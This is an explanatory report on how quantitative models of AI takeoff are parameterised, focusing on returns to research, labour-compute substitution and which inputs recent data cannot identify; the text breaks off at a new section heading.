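# Setting the parameters of AI takeoff models that present-day data cannot constrain

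## What a takeoff model calculates and what it must be told

A takeoff model is a quantitative model of how fast artificial intelligence would improve once AI systems do a large part of AI research. It calculates a path over time, such as how long AI takes to get from one milestone to another, or how many years of ordinary progress happen in a single year. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Economists have since developed tools for testing that claim, chiefly the theory of growth through research, in which researchers produce new ideas and ideas tend to become harder to find. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) trace the economic literature on the question to a 2017 paper by Philippe Aghion,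 Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones on automation and growth, and to a model that Tom Davidson published in 2023. Cunningham and colleagues disagree with Good that an explosion is certain, because diminishing returns or a scarce input could prevent one even if AI took over all AI research.

AI progress has two broad sources: more computing power, or compute, and better software. In this field, software means everything other than compute that makes AI better, namely algorithms, training data, fine-tuning, and scaffolding (the tools and programs built around a model). Effective compute is the compute used in a training run multiplied by the efficiency of the software. A developer that makes its software ten times as efficient therefore increases its effective compute by one order of magnitude (OOM), a factor of ten, with the same chips.

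Most takeoff models focus on software. The usual reason is that a developer can use a better algorithm almost immediately to train the next AI, whereas a better chip design takes a long time to reach mass production. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) give this reason in *Takeoff Forecast*, the supplement to their AI 2027 scenario.

### The loop in three equations

An AI company that wants more research labour today mostly has to hire people. If AI could do the research, every software improvement would let the company run more AI researchers, or better ones, on the chips it already owns. Those researchers would improve the software further, adding to the research workforce again. Whether this loop speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly the remaining improvements get harder to find.

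Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden put the loop into equations in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their simulation begins when a company deploys AI that fully automates AI research, and it holds compute fixed from then on:

Ṡ = a · R^λ · S^(1−β)

R = (bL)^α · (cC)^(1−α)

L = d · S

S is the level of software and Ṡ is the rate at which it improves. R is research input, which combines cognitive labour L with C, the compute available for experiments. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for crowding. Researchers working in parallel duplicate and obstruct one another's work, so doubling research input less than doubles the pace of improvement when λ is below 1. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder improvements become to find as software gets better, and α (alpha) is the weight of labour, as opposed to compute, in research. The growth rates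 at the start of the simulation determine the scaling constants a, b, c and d.

The equation for R has the Cobb-Douglas form, so one per cent more labour always raises research input by α per cent, however little compute there is for each researcher. Each extra unit of labour adds less than the one before, but it always adds something. This form assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and experiment compute. Forethought flags this assumption as important, and critics dispute it.

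The equation for L depends on an unusual unit for software. In this model, software "doubles" when an improvement helps research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same compute would. If an improvement makes each AI cleverer rather than reducing the compute it needs, the modeller has to estimate how many extra copies would have sped up research by the same amount. This definition makes labour (L) proportional to software (S), but measuring S now requires a difficult judgement about how much extra cleverness helps research.

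### How each doubling compares with the last

Dividing the equation for Ṡ by S gives software's growth rate. Substituting the other two equations into it, with C constant, leaves

Ṡ/S = constant × S^(λα − β)

Two forces meet in that exponent. When software doubles, AI labour doubles with it, and this multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λα). The same doubling uses up some of the easier ideas, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−β). The time needed for a doubling, T, varies inversely with the growth rate, so

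T(2S) = T(S) × 2^(β − λα)

Forethought rewrites this with two quantities that are easier to relate to evidence. The first is p = λα, the number of times the pace of progress would double if the amount of parallel labour suddenly doubled. The other is r = λα/β, the returns to research (r_cog in the paper's notation). Since β equals p/r, the rule becomes

T(2S) = T(S) × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

If r is 1, the exponent is zero and every doubling takes as long as the one before, which is ordinary exponential growth. If r is above 1, the exponent is negative and the doublings get shorter, and if r is below 1, they get longer. p does not affect which of these happens, only how sharply the pace changes.

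More intuitively, r is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If human researchers do the work and their number grows steadily while experiment compute stays fixed, software growth settles at the rate where the effect of extra labour (λα times the growth of labour) offsets the effect of harder problems (β times the growth of software). Software then grows r times as fast as labour, so an analyst can look for r in historical records of inputs and outputs. When software supplies the labour instead, each round of research goes faster than the last if r is above 1, because the workforce grows by more than the last round required, while if r is below 1 the workforce grows too slowly to keep up with the rising difficulty.

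### A worked example

If p = 0.3, Forethought's median, and r = 2.5, the pace of progress doubles 0.3 × (1 − 1/2.5) = 0.18 times for each doubling of software, or once in about five and a half doublings (the paper rounds this to five). Each doubling takes roughly 12% less time than the one before. If r = 0.6 instead, the same formula gives −0.2, so each doubling takes about 15% longer and the pace halves every five doublings.

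Calculating how many days this takes requires a starting speed. Forethought assumes that software has doubled every three months in recent years, in Forethought's own units, and its median guess is that automating research would initially make software progress eight times as fast. The first doubling would then take about eleven days. The table shows the later doublings, with r held constant.

| Doubling of software | r = 2.5 | r = 1 | r = 0.6 |
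|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 11 days | 11 days | 11 days |
| 6th | 6 days | 11 days | 23 days |
| 11th | 3 days | 11 days | 46 days |
| 16th | 2 days | 11 days | 91 days |

In the right-hand column, progress has slowed to its old rate of one doubling every three months by the sixteenth doubling. But the previous fifteen doublings, an improvement of more than 30,000-fold, took about a year and a half instead of the almost four years they would have taken at the old rate. A loop with r below 1 can therefore still produce a very fast year or two if the initial speed-up is large. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) draws the same distinction using a quantity modelled on an epidemic's reproduction number. When that number exceeds 1, small improvements compound from one development cycle to the next. The number can pass 1 before anyone sees an acceleration, and progress can be rapid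 even if it never does.

In the left-hand column, doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into about 97 days. No real technology does that, so Forethought adds a ceiling, the effective limits of software, and lowers r by an equal step at every doubling so that it reaches zero at the ceiling. A run that starts at r = 2.5 stops accelerating 60% of the way there, counted in doublings, because r has by then fallen to 1. The steady decline is a modelling convenience. Forethought concedes that returns might worsen much sooner, or hold up until software is within one order of magnitude of the limits.

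A user of the model must therefore supply four numbers: the initial speed-up, p, the starting value of r, and the distance to the ceiling. To convert software progress into overall AI progress, Forethought assumes that software accounts for half of recent AI progress, so a year containing ten years' worth of software progress counts as five years of AI progress.

### Feedback strength

Cunningham and colleagues give a test that works for loops with more links than Forethought's. They draw the research process as a network of arrows, each with an elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the other inputs stay fixed. They multiply the elasticities along each loop to get its strength, then add the strengths to get the total response of new algorithmic improvements to the existing level of algorithmic efficiency. If the total is below 1, growth fizzles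 out. If it is exactly 1, growth stays exponential. If it is above 1, progress speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or compute, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. A total above 1 today may not stay above 1, because the elasticities can change as bottlenecks appear.

For calibration they rearrange the condition into a product of three terms, which must exceed 1:

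- the return to research, or how much algorithmic efficiency grows for a given growth in research effort;
- the response of research effort to AI capabilities;
- the response of capabilities to algorithmic efficiency.

"Return to research" in this product is a single link, while r in the Forethought model describes the entire loop, because Forethought's unit of software makes labour rise one-for-one with it. Applying the network test to the Forethought equations gives a total of (1 − β) + λα, which is above 1 exactly when r is. The two conditions therefore agree, but an estimate of the return to research in one framework cannot be used directly in the other. In July 2026, METR, a non-profit organisation that measures AI capabilities, published a research note by two of the paper's authors. The link METR (2026) considers most uncertain is how much an increase in model capabilities would raise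 the rate of algorithmic progress.

### Milestones

A modeller must also say where the climb begins and ends, and the definitions vary enough to cause trouble.

Forethought starts from ASARA ("AI Systems for AI R&D Automation"). Full automation could mean replacing each researcher with one slightly better AI or with a million far better ones, so the paper stipulates that 30 AI systems replace each human researcher. Each system is as capable as the person and thinks 30 times as fast, so cognitive labour rises 900-fold.

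Kokotajlo and Lifland begin earlier in the research process, with a superhuman coder. A company with this system could use 5% of its compute to run 30 agents for every human researcher, each completing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder, but people would still choose the experiments. In December 2025, the two forecasters and their colleagues released the AI Futures Model to replace this forecast. It starts from a less demanding milestone, an automated coder that can replace an AI company's entire coding staff.

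The next milestone is the superhuman AI researcher, which also matches the best human researcher's judgement and makes human AI researchers obsolete. It differs from an automated coder in research taste, which is skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from their results. The 2025 forecast again requires 30 times the speed and 30 times the numbers for this milestone. Forethought places ASARA below it, and probably closer to the superhuman coder, because it considers the best researcher's abilities worth much more than 30 average researchers. A speed-up estimated for ASARA therefore doesn't apply to a superhuman AI researcher, even though both systems automate research.

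Superintelligence, the usual end point, is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo and Lifland quantify "much better" by requiring that, at every cognitive task, the AI's lead over the best human professional be twice the best professional's lead over the median one. The AI's lead would be hard to measure because nobody has seen performance so far beyond the human range.

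### The main models and their inputs

Davidson's 2023 model has the broadest scope. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, it ranks every AI by the effective compute needed to train it and estimates how long the world takes to get from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them. During that period, AI attracts investment and speeds up research on software and chips. The model uses sixteen main parameters and fifty additional ones. Epoch AI, a research institute, coded the model and ran its simulations. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the public website where users can enter their own parameter values.

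In the AI 2027 supplement, Kokotajlo and Lifland instead estimate how long humans alone, with fixed hardware, would need to cross each gap between milestones. They then divide that time by a progress multiplier, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software progress. At a constant multiplier of 10, a gap that would take humans ten years would take one year. In their simulation, the multiplier rises over each gap from the value they guessed for the earlier milestone to the value they guessed for the later one.

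The AI Futures Model splits research into coding and taste. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) treats the two as one skill, and presents its model as a forecast of when AI will automate research, not of what happens afterwards. The split lets the AI Futures Model continue past that point, with a second phase in which better-than-human taste drives further acceleration.

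| Model | Authors and date | Inputs it must be given |
|---|---|---|
| Compute-centric model | Davidson, 2023 | Effective compute needed to automate 20% and 100% of tasks; investment growth; returns to software and hardware research; substitution between labour and other inputs; penalty for parallel work |
| AI 2027 takeoff supplement | Kokotajlo and Lifland, April 2025 | Human-only time for each gap between milestones; progress multiplier at each milestone |
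| Software intelligence explosion model | Davidson and Houlden for Forethought, August 2025 | Initial speed-up; r; p; distance to effective limits |
| AI Futures Model | Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, December 2025 | Spread of research taste among humans; rate at which AI taste improves with effective compute; rate at which ideas get harder to find; substitution between coding labour and experiment compute; future compute and staff |
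| Economics of recursive self-improvement | Cunningham and colleagues, September 2026 | Return to research; response of research effort to capabilities; response of capabilities to algorithmic efficiency; five further elasticities if AI revenue or economic growth pays for more compute and data |

Unlike the others, the last model mainly calculates whether the loop sustains itself, rather than a date or a duration.

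Six inputs matter most when a modeller extends these calculations beyond what has been observed. Returns to research determine whether each doubling takes less or more time than the last, and how long that pattern continues. Substitution between labour and experiment compute determines whether a 900-fold increase in labour can be put to use. Forethought sets the elasticity of substitution at 1; at a lower value, scarce compute would cap the gain. Research taste determines how much an AI gets out of each experiment once it has passed the best human, a range in which there are no people to measure. Feedback strength covers the whole loop, including the link from capability to research output, which METR finds highly uncertain. In the Forethought model, doubling the initial speed-up makes the whole episode run twice as fast. Distance to the limits of software determines how long any acceleration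 can last and the level it reaches, and Forethought says it is most uncertain about this input.

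## How to tell which inputs recent data leave open

Some inputs to a takeoff model are unknown only because AI companies keep the figures private. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much the companies spend running AI systems for their own research, but any company could publish its own figure. Other inputs would remain unknown even if the companies published everything. Economists call a parameter identified if the available data could determine its value, given the model, and unidentified if very different values fit the data equally well.

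A thought experiment separates the two cases. Suppose every AI company released its complete records up to today, including salaries, experiments and chip use. Could an analyst calculate the parameter from them? The answer is no if any of these holds:

- The inputs grew together, so the analyst cannot separate their effects. The elasticity of substitution between labour and experiment compute has this problem.
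- The records give the slope of a relationship over the range that companies have covered, but the model needs the whole curve. An example is the path that r, the returns to research, follows as software approaches its limits.
- The quantity comes into existence only at a milestone that no AI has reached, such as the gain in research speed from taste beyond the best human's.

Whether data can settle a parameter depends on the model as well as the data. Forethought sets the elasticity of substitution at 1, which leaves only α, the weight of labour, to estimate. A company that minimises its costs spends on each input in proportion to that input's output elasticity, which for labour is α. Complete spending records would therefore be enough to calculate α, but they would contain no evidence that 1 was the right elasticity of substitution.

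### Why parallel growth hides the elasticity of substitution

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine labour and experiment compute in a constant-elasticity (CES) function. With equal weights it is

R = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

R is research effort, L is labour and C is experiment compute, with L and C both set to 1 at the start. σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between L and C. If σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits what the other can add, while if σ is above 1, enough of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes R = √(L × C), the Cobb-Douglas form with equal weights.

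The function has constant returns, meaning that multiplying both inputs by some number multiplies effort by the same number. If labour and compute both triple, each term inside the bracket grows by a factor of 3^ρ. That factor comes outside the bracket, where the exponent 1/ρ turns it back into 3, so effort triples whatever σ is. After five such years, effort has grown 243-fold at every value of σ, so an analyst with perfect records of all five years could not tell which value was correct. Recent history is close to this case, since Cunningham and colleagues estimate that labour and experiment compute have both been growing about threefold a year.

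This example multiplies labour by 900, as Forethought does when AI takes over research, and leaves compute at 1. The arithmetic is original to this report.

- At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1, and R = 1/(½ × 1/900 + ½) = 1.998, or about 2.
- At σ = 1, R = √900 = 30.
- At σ = 2, ρ is ½, and R = (½ × √900 + ½)² = 15.5², or about 240.

Two modellers could agree on every past observation and still differ 120-fold on how much research effort the new AI workforce provides. At σ = 0.5, even infinite labour would only double research effort.

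Labour and compute have not grown at exactly the same rate. In estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect, staff at leading companies grows two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold. If labour grows 2.5-fold a year and compute 3.3-fold, effort rises over three years by about 22-fold at σ = 0.5, 24-fold at σ = 1 and 25-fold at σ = 2. An analyst who could measure effort precisely might use those differences to estimate σ. But analysts have to infer effort from software progress, and estimates of that progress for the whole development process range from 3.5-fold to tenfold a year. That uncertainty is much larger than the 14% difference in effort between σ = 0.5 and σ = 2 after three years.

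Algorithms and training compute have also risen together, which creates the same difficulty at a later step in the loop. The usual model sets capabilities equal to A × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Cunningham and colleagues offer an extreme alternative, min(A, T) × T, in which better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to use them. The two formulas give identical results as long as T is larger than A. If compute stopped growing, capabilities would keep rising under the usual model but level off at T² under the alternative. Evidence that algorithmic progress has favoured large training runs counts against the usual model. But researchers may have looked for algorithms that suit large runs because they expected more compute, and they might look for different ones if compute were fixed.

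### What a ratio of growth rates can and cannot show

An analyst can still find some parameters when quantities grow in parallel. For example, on a balanced growth path, where each quantity grows at its own constant rate, an analyst can find the return to research by dividing one growth rate by another.

To see why, write g_S for the growth rate of software and g_R for the growth rate of research effort. In the equations of the Forethought model, g_S is a constant times R^λ × S^(−β). Taking logarithms and following the change over time gives

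proportional change in g_S per year = λ × g_R − β × g_S

On a balanced path g_S is constant, so the left-hand side is zero and g_S/g_R = λ/β. That ratio is the return to total research effort. Multiplying it by α gives Forethought's r, the return to labour alone.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) give an example in *Estimating Idea Production* where this shortcut works well. Between 1948 and 2014, US productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research input by 5.15%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a return of 0.27, and fitting a full statistical model to the same data gave about 0.25. The shortcut is less reliable when λ is small.

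The assumption of balanced growth also fails when growth accelerates. The left-hand side of the equation is then positive, so λ × g_R exceeds β × g_S, and the ratio g_S/g_R is less than the true return, λ/β. Suppose, for illustration, that λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, so the true return is 1.5, and that effort and software both triple each year, a continuous growth rate of about 1.1. Then g_S/g_R is 1, but the growth rate of software is itself rising at 0.66 − 0.44 = 0.22, or 22% a year. An analyst who assumed balanced growth would report a return of 1 and conclude that research was only just keeping up with the rising difficulty.

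Under full automation, the ratio of software growth to labour growth cannot be used to estimate r. The Forethought model assumes AI labour is proportional to software, so the two grow at the same rate and the ratio is 1 whether r is 0.6 or 2.5. An analyst would have to check whether each doubling took less time than the last, which is possible only once the episode has begun. Cunningham and colleagues consider past algorithmic progress steady enough to justify using the ratio as a benchmark, but they do not expect balanced growth to continue if self-improvement takes off. They list measuring the return away from the balanced path as future work.

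A ratio taken from the years of human research is therefore a reasonable estimate for those years. Using it in a takeoff model means also assuming that λ and β stay the same when growth is many times faster. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that economists have validated these models only against growth of a few per cent a year.

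### When the record stops short of the forecast

Even an accurate estimate of today's returns covers only the progress researchers have already made. Chan and colleagues calculate that, under full automation and with no other bottleneck, the pace of AI progress could increase tenfold within about a year and a half. Software would have to double about nine times to reach that pace. The calculation holds r constant throughout, although Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1.

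For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. That is about nine and a half doublings, and the forecast extends almost that many beyond the present. The record is useful evidence, but it is consistent both with a model that holds r constant for nine more doublings and with one that lets r fall to 1 after four.

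A slope measured from small improvements can mispredict the effect of large ones. Suppose that training an AI involves two necessary processes, each using half of the compute, and that AI researchers can improve only one of them. At first, a 1% improvement in that process raises overall efficiency by about 0.5%. Extending this slope to a tenfold improvement predicts an overall gain of √10, or 3.2-fold. The actual gain is 1.8-fold, because the unimproved process still takes half of the original compute. Even an unlimited improvement would only double overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues use a case like this to explain how AI research could produce a "growth spurt" that soon stalls. In its early months, the spurt would look the same as the start of a lasting acceleration.

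A company can compare its researchers' taste, and it can compare an AI's taste with theirs while the AI is no better than the best of them. But it has no records of research guided by better judgement than the best human's. Each year adds data on returns to research, but there will be no direct observations of superhuman taste until an AI has it, and by then the forecast will have lost most of its use.

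### What new data would have to contain

A longer series of the same kind helps little. In the American data, the logarithms of productivity and research input have a correlation of 0.974. Erdil and colleagues show that, for estimating λ and β separately, this correlation multiplies the effective number of observations by 1 − 0.974², or about 0.05. Their 67 annual figures are therefore equivalent to about three independent ones, and getting the equivalent of 30 would take almost 600 years of data. Monthly figures wouldn't help if the two series also moved together from month to month, and at a correlation of 1 no number of observations would be enough.

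Some takeoff models require λ as well as the return. Forethought's p, for example, equals λα. If λ is positive, the American data constrain the ratio λ/β fairly well, with an estimate of 0.25 and a standard error of 0.056, but the estimate of λ alone is 1.33 with a standard error of 0.82. An analyst could therefore know whether doublings get shorter without knowing by how much.

Erdil and colleagues also ran a check that a modeller can apply to almost any parameter. They set λ to zero, meaning that research input has no effect on productivity, and measured how much worse the model fitted. The fit worsened so little that they could not reject zero at the usual level of significance. Confidence in a positive λ therefore has to come from something other than this series, though few economists would take the result to mean that research is useless. If a takeoff model fits the past about equally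 well with a parameter at half or double its chosen value, the modeller has chosen that value on other grounds and should state them.

The most useful evidence on substitution between research labour and experiment compute would come from changing one while holding the other fixed. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies randomly assign research teams different amounts of each, perhaps using AI labour to reduce the cost. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The CES function above shows roughly how much an input would have to change.

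| Change in inputs | Effort at σ = 0.5 | Effort at σ = 1 | Effort at σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour and compute both × 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Labour × 2, compute fixed | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| Labour × 10, compute fixed | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| Labour × 900, compute fixed | 2 | 30 | 240 |

Doubling the number of researchers barely separates the three cases, and a manager's guess probably could not distinguish a 33% gain from a 46% gain. A tenfold change would separate them well, but a modeller who applied the answer to a 900-fold increase would still be assuming that the elasticity stays constant over the remaining 90-fold. Price changes could substitute for an experiment, but Whitfill and Wu tried them on 27 firm-years of data and got 2.58 from one specification and an impossible −0.10 from the other.

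The inputs may now be growing at different rates without an experiment to separate them. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference, which means running AI systems to write code, had grown 100-fold in six months. That breaks the earlier pattern, in which the inputs grew in parallel. It isn't enough to determine the elasticity, because the AI systems were improving over the same months and OpenAI presumably shifted compute towards them for that reason. Estimating the elasticity would also require a matching measure of algorithmic progress, and public estimates of training compute since 2024 are weak.

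When the shape of a curve is uncertain, analysts need measurements from further along it, over a range wide enough to show whether the slope is changing. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues ask for estimates of how capabilities respond to effective compute that extend past 2024.

If neither kind of evidence is available, a modeller can use a proxy, a measured quantity that should behave like the missing one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that, among proxies with reasonable data, ordinary software research is perhaps the most relevant to frontier AI research. Erdil and colleagues, for example, study Stockfish, a chess engine updated frequently since 2013. The modeller still has to argue that the proxy behaves like the missing quantity. Software and AI researchers both look for programs that do the same job with less computing, which supports the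 comparison. But AI research may depend much more on large experiments, in which case a return estimated from programmers' labour alone would be too optimistic for an AI company with fixed compute.

### How far a steady trend reaches

A forecaster might object that all this is unnecessary, because one can extend the trend in AI progress without knowing the elasticity of substitution. The trend already contains the combined effect of labour, compute, crowding and rising difficulty, and it has stayed fairly smooth while the underlying methods changed.

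This reply is right for the near future, as the first row of the table shows. As long as labour and compute keep tripling together, effort triples at every value of σ, so the forecaster doesn't need to know σ. The reply is also right about the relationship between capabilities and training compute, which has been close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale across many orders of magnitude. That is good evidence about the next one.

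Chan and colleagues rely on this kind of reasoning for the run-up to automation. METR measures the length of tasks that AI can complete by how long they take a human expert. That length at first doubled about every seven months, and since 2024 it has doubled about every three months. If the faster trend continues, AI would be able to complete tasks of several months by mid-2028, though Chan and colleagues call this projection tentative. The choice of trend matters even over the 21 months from September 2026 to mid-2028. The faster trend gives seven doublings, or a 128-fold increase, while the slower one gives three, or an eightfold increase.

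Extending the trend is harder to justify once AI labour starts to grow much faster than experiment compute. The two have grown smoothly in parallel so far, and that history contains almost no information about what happens when one outgrows the other. The trend can therefore help forecasters estimate when an automated coder will arrive, but it is much less useful for estimating the speed of progress afterwards. It can also be trusted for less calendar time as progress speeds up. If a forecaster trusts it for two more years of progress at today's pace, that much progress would take about ten weeks at ten times the pace.

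## Estimating returns to research when the researchers are AIs

Returns to research, r, determine whether each doubling of software efficiency takes less time than the one before. Nobody has a record of research done entirely by AIs, so modellers estimate r from data on human researchers and then adjust it. They begin by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research input, as described earlier.

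Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, explains r by counting research papers. Suppose one AI writes one paper a month, and two papers double its efficiency, so that the same hardware can then run two AIs. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two AIs finish in a month and a half and progress speeds up. If it takes six papers, they need three months and progress slows. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last. That factor is 2 when r = 1, about 1.8 when r = 1.2, and about 3.2 when r = 0.6. Much of the argument about r is therefore about whether the next doubling will take slightly less or slightly more than twice as much work.

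### The record of human software research

Erdil and colleagues estimated r for five areas of software. They usually defined efficiency as getting the same result with less computing, or with less data in reinforcement learning, where an AI learns by trial and error. They measured research input by counting the people who had published on the subject. For chess, they used the number of tests run each day on the platform where Stockfish's developers try out changes.

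| Area | Period | Growth in efficiency | Growth in research input | Simple ratio | Estimate of r (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | doubled every 9 months | about 590-fold | 1.45 | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | doubled every 11 months | about 6-fold | 1.66 | 1.6 (0.5 to 3.7) |
| SAT solvers (programs that check whether logical conditions can all hold at once) | 1997–2018 | doubled every 2 years | about 6-fold | 4.17 | 3.5 (1.3 to 6.9) |
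| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | doubled every 6.3 years | about 4-fold | 1.51 | 1.1 (0.2 to 3.1) |
| Chess (Stockfish) | 2013–2024 | 55% a year | about 10-fold | 2.4 | 0.8 (0.6 to 1.1) |

The total growth in input follows from the growth rates and ratios that Erdil and colleagues report, and the chess interval follows from their standard error of 0.15.

Chess has by far the best data, with 255 measurements of Stockfish's strength, and it is the only area where the estimated return is below 1. At a return of 0.8, testing that grows by 23% a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year. Stockfish was improving at 55% a year, which could not last according to the fitted model. Simply dividing 55 by 23 treats that rate as permanent and gives a return three times too high. The fit also has weaknesses. Erdil and colleagues did not correct for the possibility that developers run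 more tests when they expect improvements, which would make the tests partly a result of progress. The return to extra tests may also differ from the return to extra researchers.

For each of the other four areas, the only observation is the average growth of efficiency over the whole period. That is too little for an ordinary statistical fit, so Erdil and colleagues started with a prior distribution, the probabilities assigned to a parameter's possible values before seeing the data. Their prior had a median of 1 and a 90% interval from 0.03 to 37.5. For computer vision, the single growth rate narrowed that interval to 0.8 to 2.4. The narrower interval is valid only if the model is right, which one data point cannot test. Erdil and colleagues warn that the results depend on the exact prior and on the measure of input, and that the intervals leave out some of the uncertainty. For SAT solvers,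 they inferred even the growth rate indirectly, by combining another paper's statement that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware with the traditional two-year doubling time for hardware.

The choice of input matters most for computer vision, because Forethought builds on that estimate. The count included only researchers who had published on both computer vision and deep learning. Few people had done so in 2012, so the count grew quickly from a low base. If a broader count had grown 30-fold instead of 590-fold, simple division would have given a return of 2.7 instead of 1.45. The estimate could just as easily be too high, because vision researchers also had more computing power every year, and counting only people attributes to them whatever the extra computing achieved.

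In a March 2025 Forethought paper, Eth and Davidson used these estimates to argue that r is probably above 1 today. They gave computer vision more weight than the other four areas and added a rough calculation for algorithms of every kind. In the median class of algorithms, efficiency on large problems had improved by 28% a year, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees had grown by about 7% a year. The ratio is 4, though they advise particular caution about that figure. They also reasoned that the efficiency data omit two further gains. Techniques applied after the main training run might raise r by up to a factor of two, and new capabilities could plausibly raise it by another factor of two. Their best guess for r was 1 to 4, which they cut to 0.5 to 2 because hardware would stop growing in their scenario.

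### Forethought's chain from 1.4 to 1.2

Five months later, Davidson and Houlden replaced that range with a single median, which they reached through a chain of adjustments. Forethought's steps are below, with the factor each one implies.

| Step | Factor | r afterwards | What the step rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return in computer vision | | 1.4 | Measurement, with one observation and a prior |
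| Efficient training also buys capability | × 2 | 2.8 | Analogy with toy experiments and human productivity |
| Gains after the main training run | × 1.45 | 4 | Guess |
| Experiment compute stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 | Guess |
| Scale of hardware stops growing | × 9/16 | 1.7 | Analogy, using two measurements from computer vision |
| Returns worsen before full automation | × 0.7 | 1.2 | Guess, supported by analogy with other fields |

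The factor of 2 converts training efficiency into extra copies of the AI, the takeoff model's unit of software. A company that doubles its training efficiency can train a more capable AI, with twice the effective compute. Toy machine-learning experiments suggest that this is equivalent to about 1.7 doublings of the number of copies, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5, so Forethought uses 2. In both estimates, half a doubling comes from the new AI needing less compute to run, and the rest comes from its greater capability. Neither source of evidence involves AIs doing frontier research.

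Forethought says that post-training enhancements, such as fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolding, could let AIs think much faster, but that their returns might diminish steeply unless the underlying model also improves. It doesn't show how it gets from these two considerations to 1.45.

The next deduction looks too small by Forethought's own equations. Human researchers achieved their historical returns while experiment compute was also growing. If labour and experiment compute grow at the same rate, the return to labour alone is the historical ratio multiplied by α, the weight of labour in research. Forethought's median assumptions correspond to α = 0.5, so r should fall from 4 to 2, but the deduction only lowers it to 3. For the equations to give 3, useful experiment compute must have grown a third as fast as labour.

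Forethought gives a reason it might have grown slowly. The most informative experiments are about as large as the training run of a leading model, and those runs have grown along with the supply of compute, so companies can't run many more such experiments than before. That would justify reducing the penalty somewhat, but nobody has measured by how much.

The factor of 9/16 adjusts for losing another advantage of growing hardware. Larger machines let researchers look for algorithms that work only at the new scale, where the easiest ones have yet to be found. With fixed hardware, they would lose that supply of easy discoveries. Forethought estimates this loss by comparing two studies of image recognition. Epoch AI found that training efficiency doubled every nine months. OpenAI held the level of performance fixed, which partly removes the effect of growing scale, and found a doubling time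 of 16 months.

The gap between the two measurements may have other causes. OpenAI's study covers 2012 to 2019 and Epoch AI's covers 2012 to 2022, so faster progress after 2019 would also produce a gap, as would differences in method. OpenAI's study also holds performance fixed rather than hardware. The hardware needed to reach a given level of performance shrinks over time, and Forethought notes that progress at a truly fixed scale might be slightly faster than the OpenAI figure suggests.

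The last deduction covers the years before full automation, when people and weaker AIs will use up some of the remaining improvements. Forethought supposes that software is about ten orders of magnitude (OOMs) from its limits and that r falls evenly from 1.7 to zero over that distance, or by 0.17 per OOM. Software improves by one OOM every two years, which Forethought rounds to three OOMs by 2030, so r falls by 0.5. In a discussion of the paper, its Forethought author said he had asked various people how far efficiency could improve beyond the brain's, and called the resulting limits "especially speculative".

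### Whether the end point stays above 1

The result, 1.2, is the product of six factors, and correcting any one that is more than 20% too high would bring it below the threshold of 1. The next table changes one step at a time. The last step remains a 30% cut, because r falls by a tenth of its starting value per OOM, whatever that value is.

| Change to the chain | Final r |
|---|---|
| None | 1.2 |
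| Capability factor of 1.7, from toy experiments alone | 1.0 |
| Capability factor of 2.5, from human productivity alone | 1.5 |
| Experiment compute factor of 0.5, from the model's equations | 0.8 |
| No deduction for hardware scale | 2.1 |
| Starting return of 0.8, as in chess | 0.7 |
| Starting return of 2.4, the top of the computer vision interval | 2.1 |

Using only the toy experiments is easy to defend, since Forethought gives them more weight than the human studies, and it lowers r to almost exactly 1. Also using the lower factor for experiment compute brings r down to 0.7. Someone who thinks the two vision studies differ only because they cover different years can argue just as reasonably for 2.1. The chain is useful for showing where people disagree, but it doesn't establish whether a software loop would accelerate. Forethought's wide range for r, from 0.4 to 3.6, is easier to defend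 than its median.

In a post for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill describe the data and assumptions behind the debate as "shakier than most people realize" and call for experiments. One experiment would give research teams a fixed amount of hardware for a year or two and record how quickly they improved efficiency on it. The results could replace the weakest analogy in the reasoning.

### Applying a human return to an AI workforce

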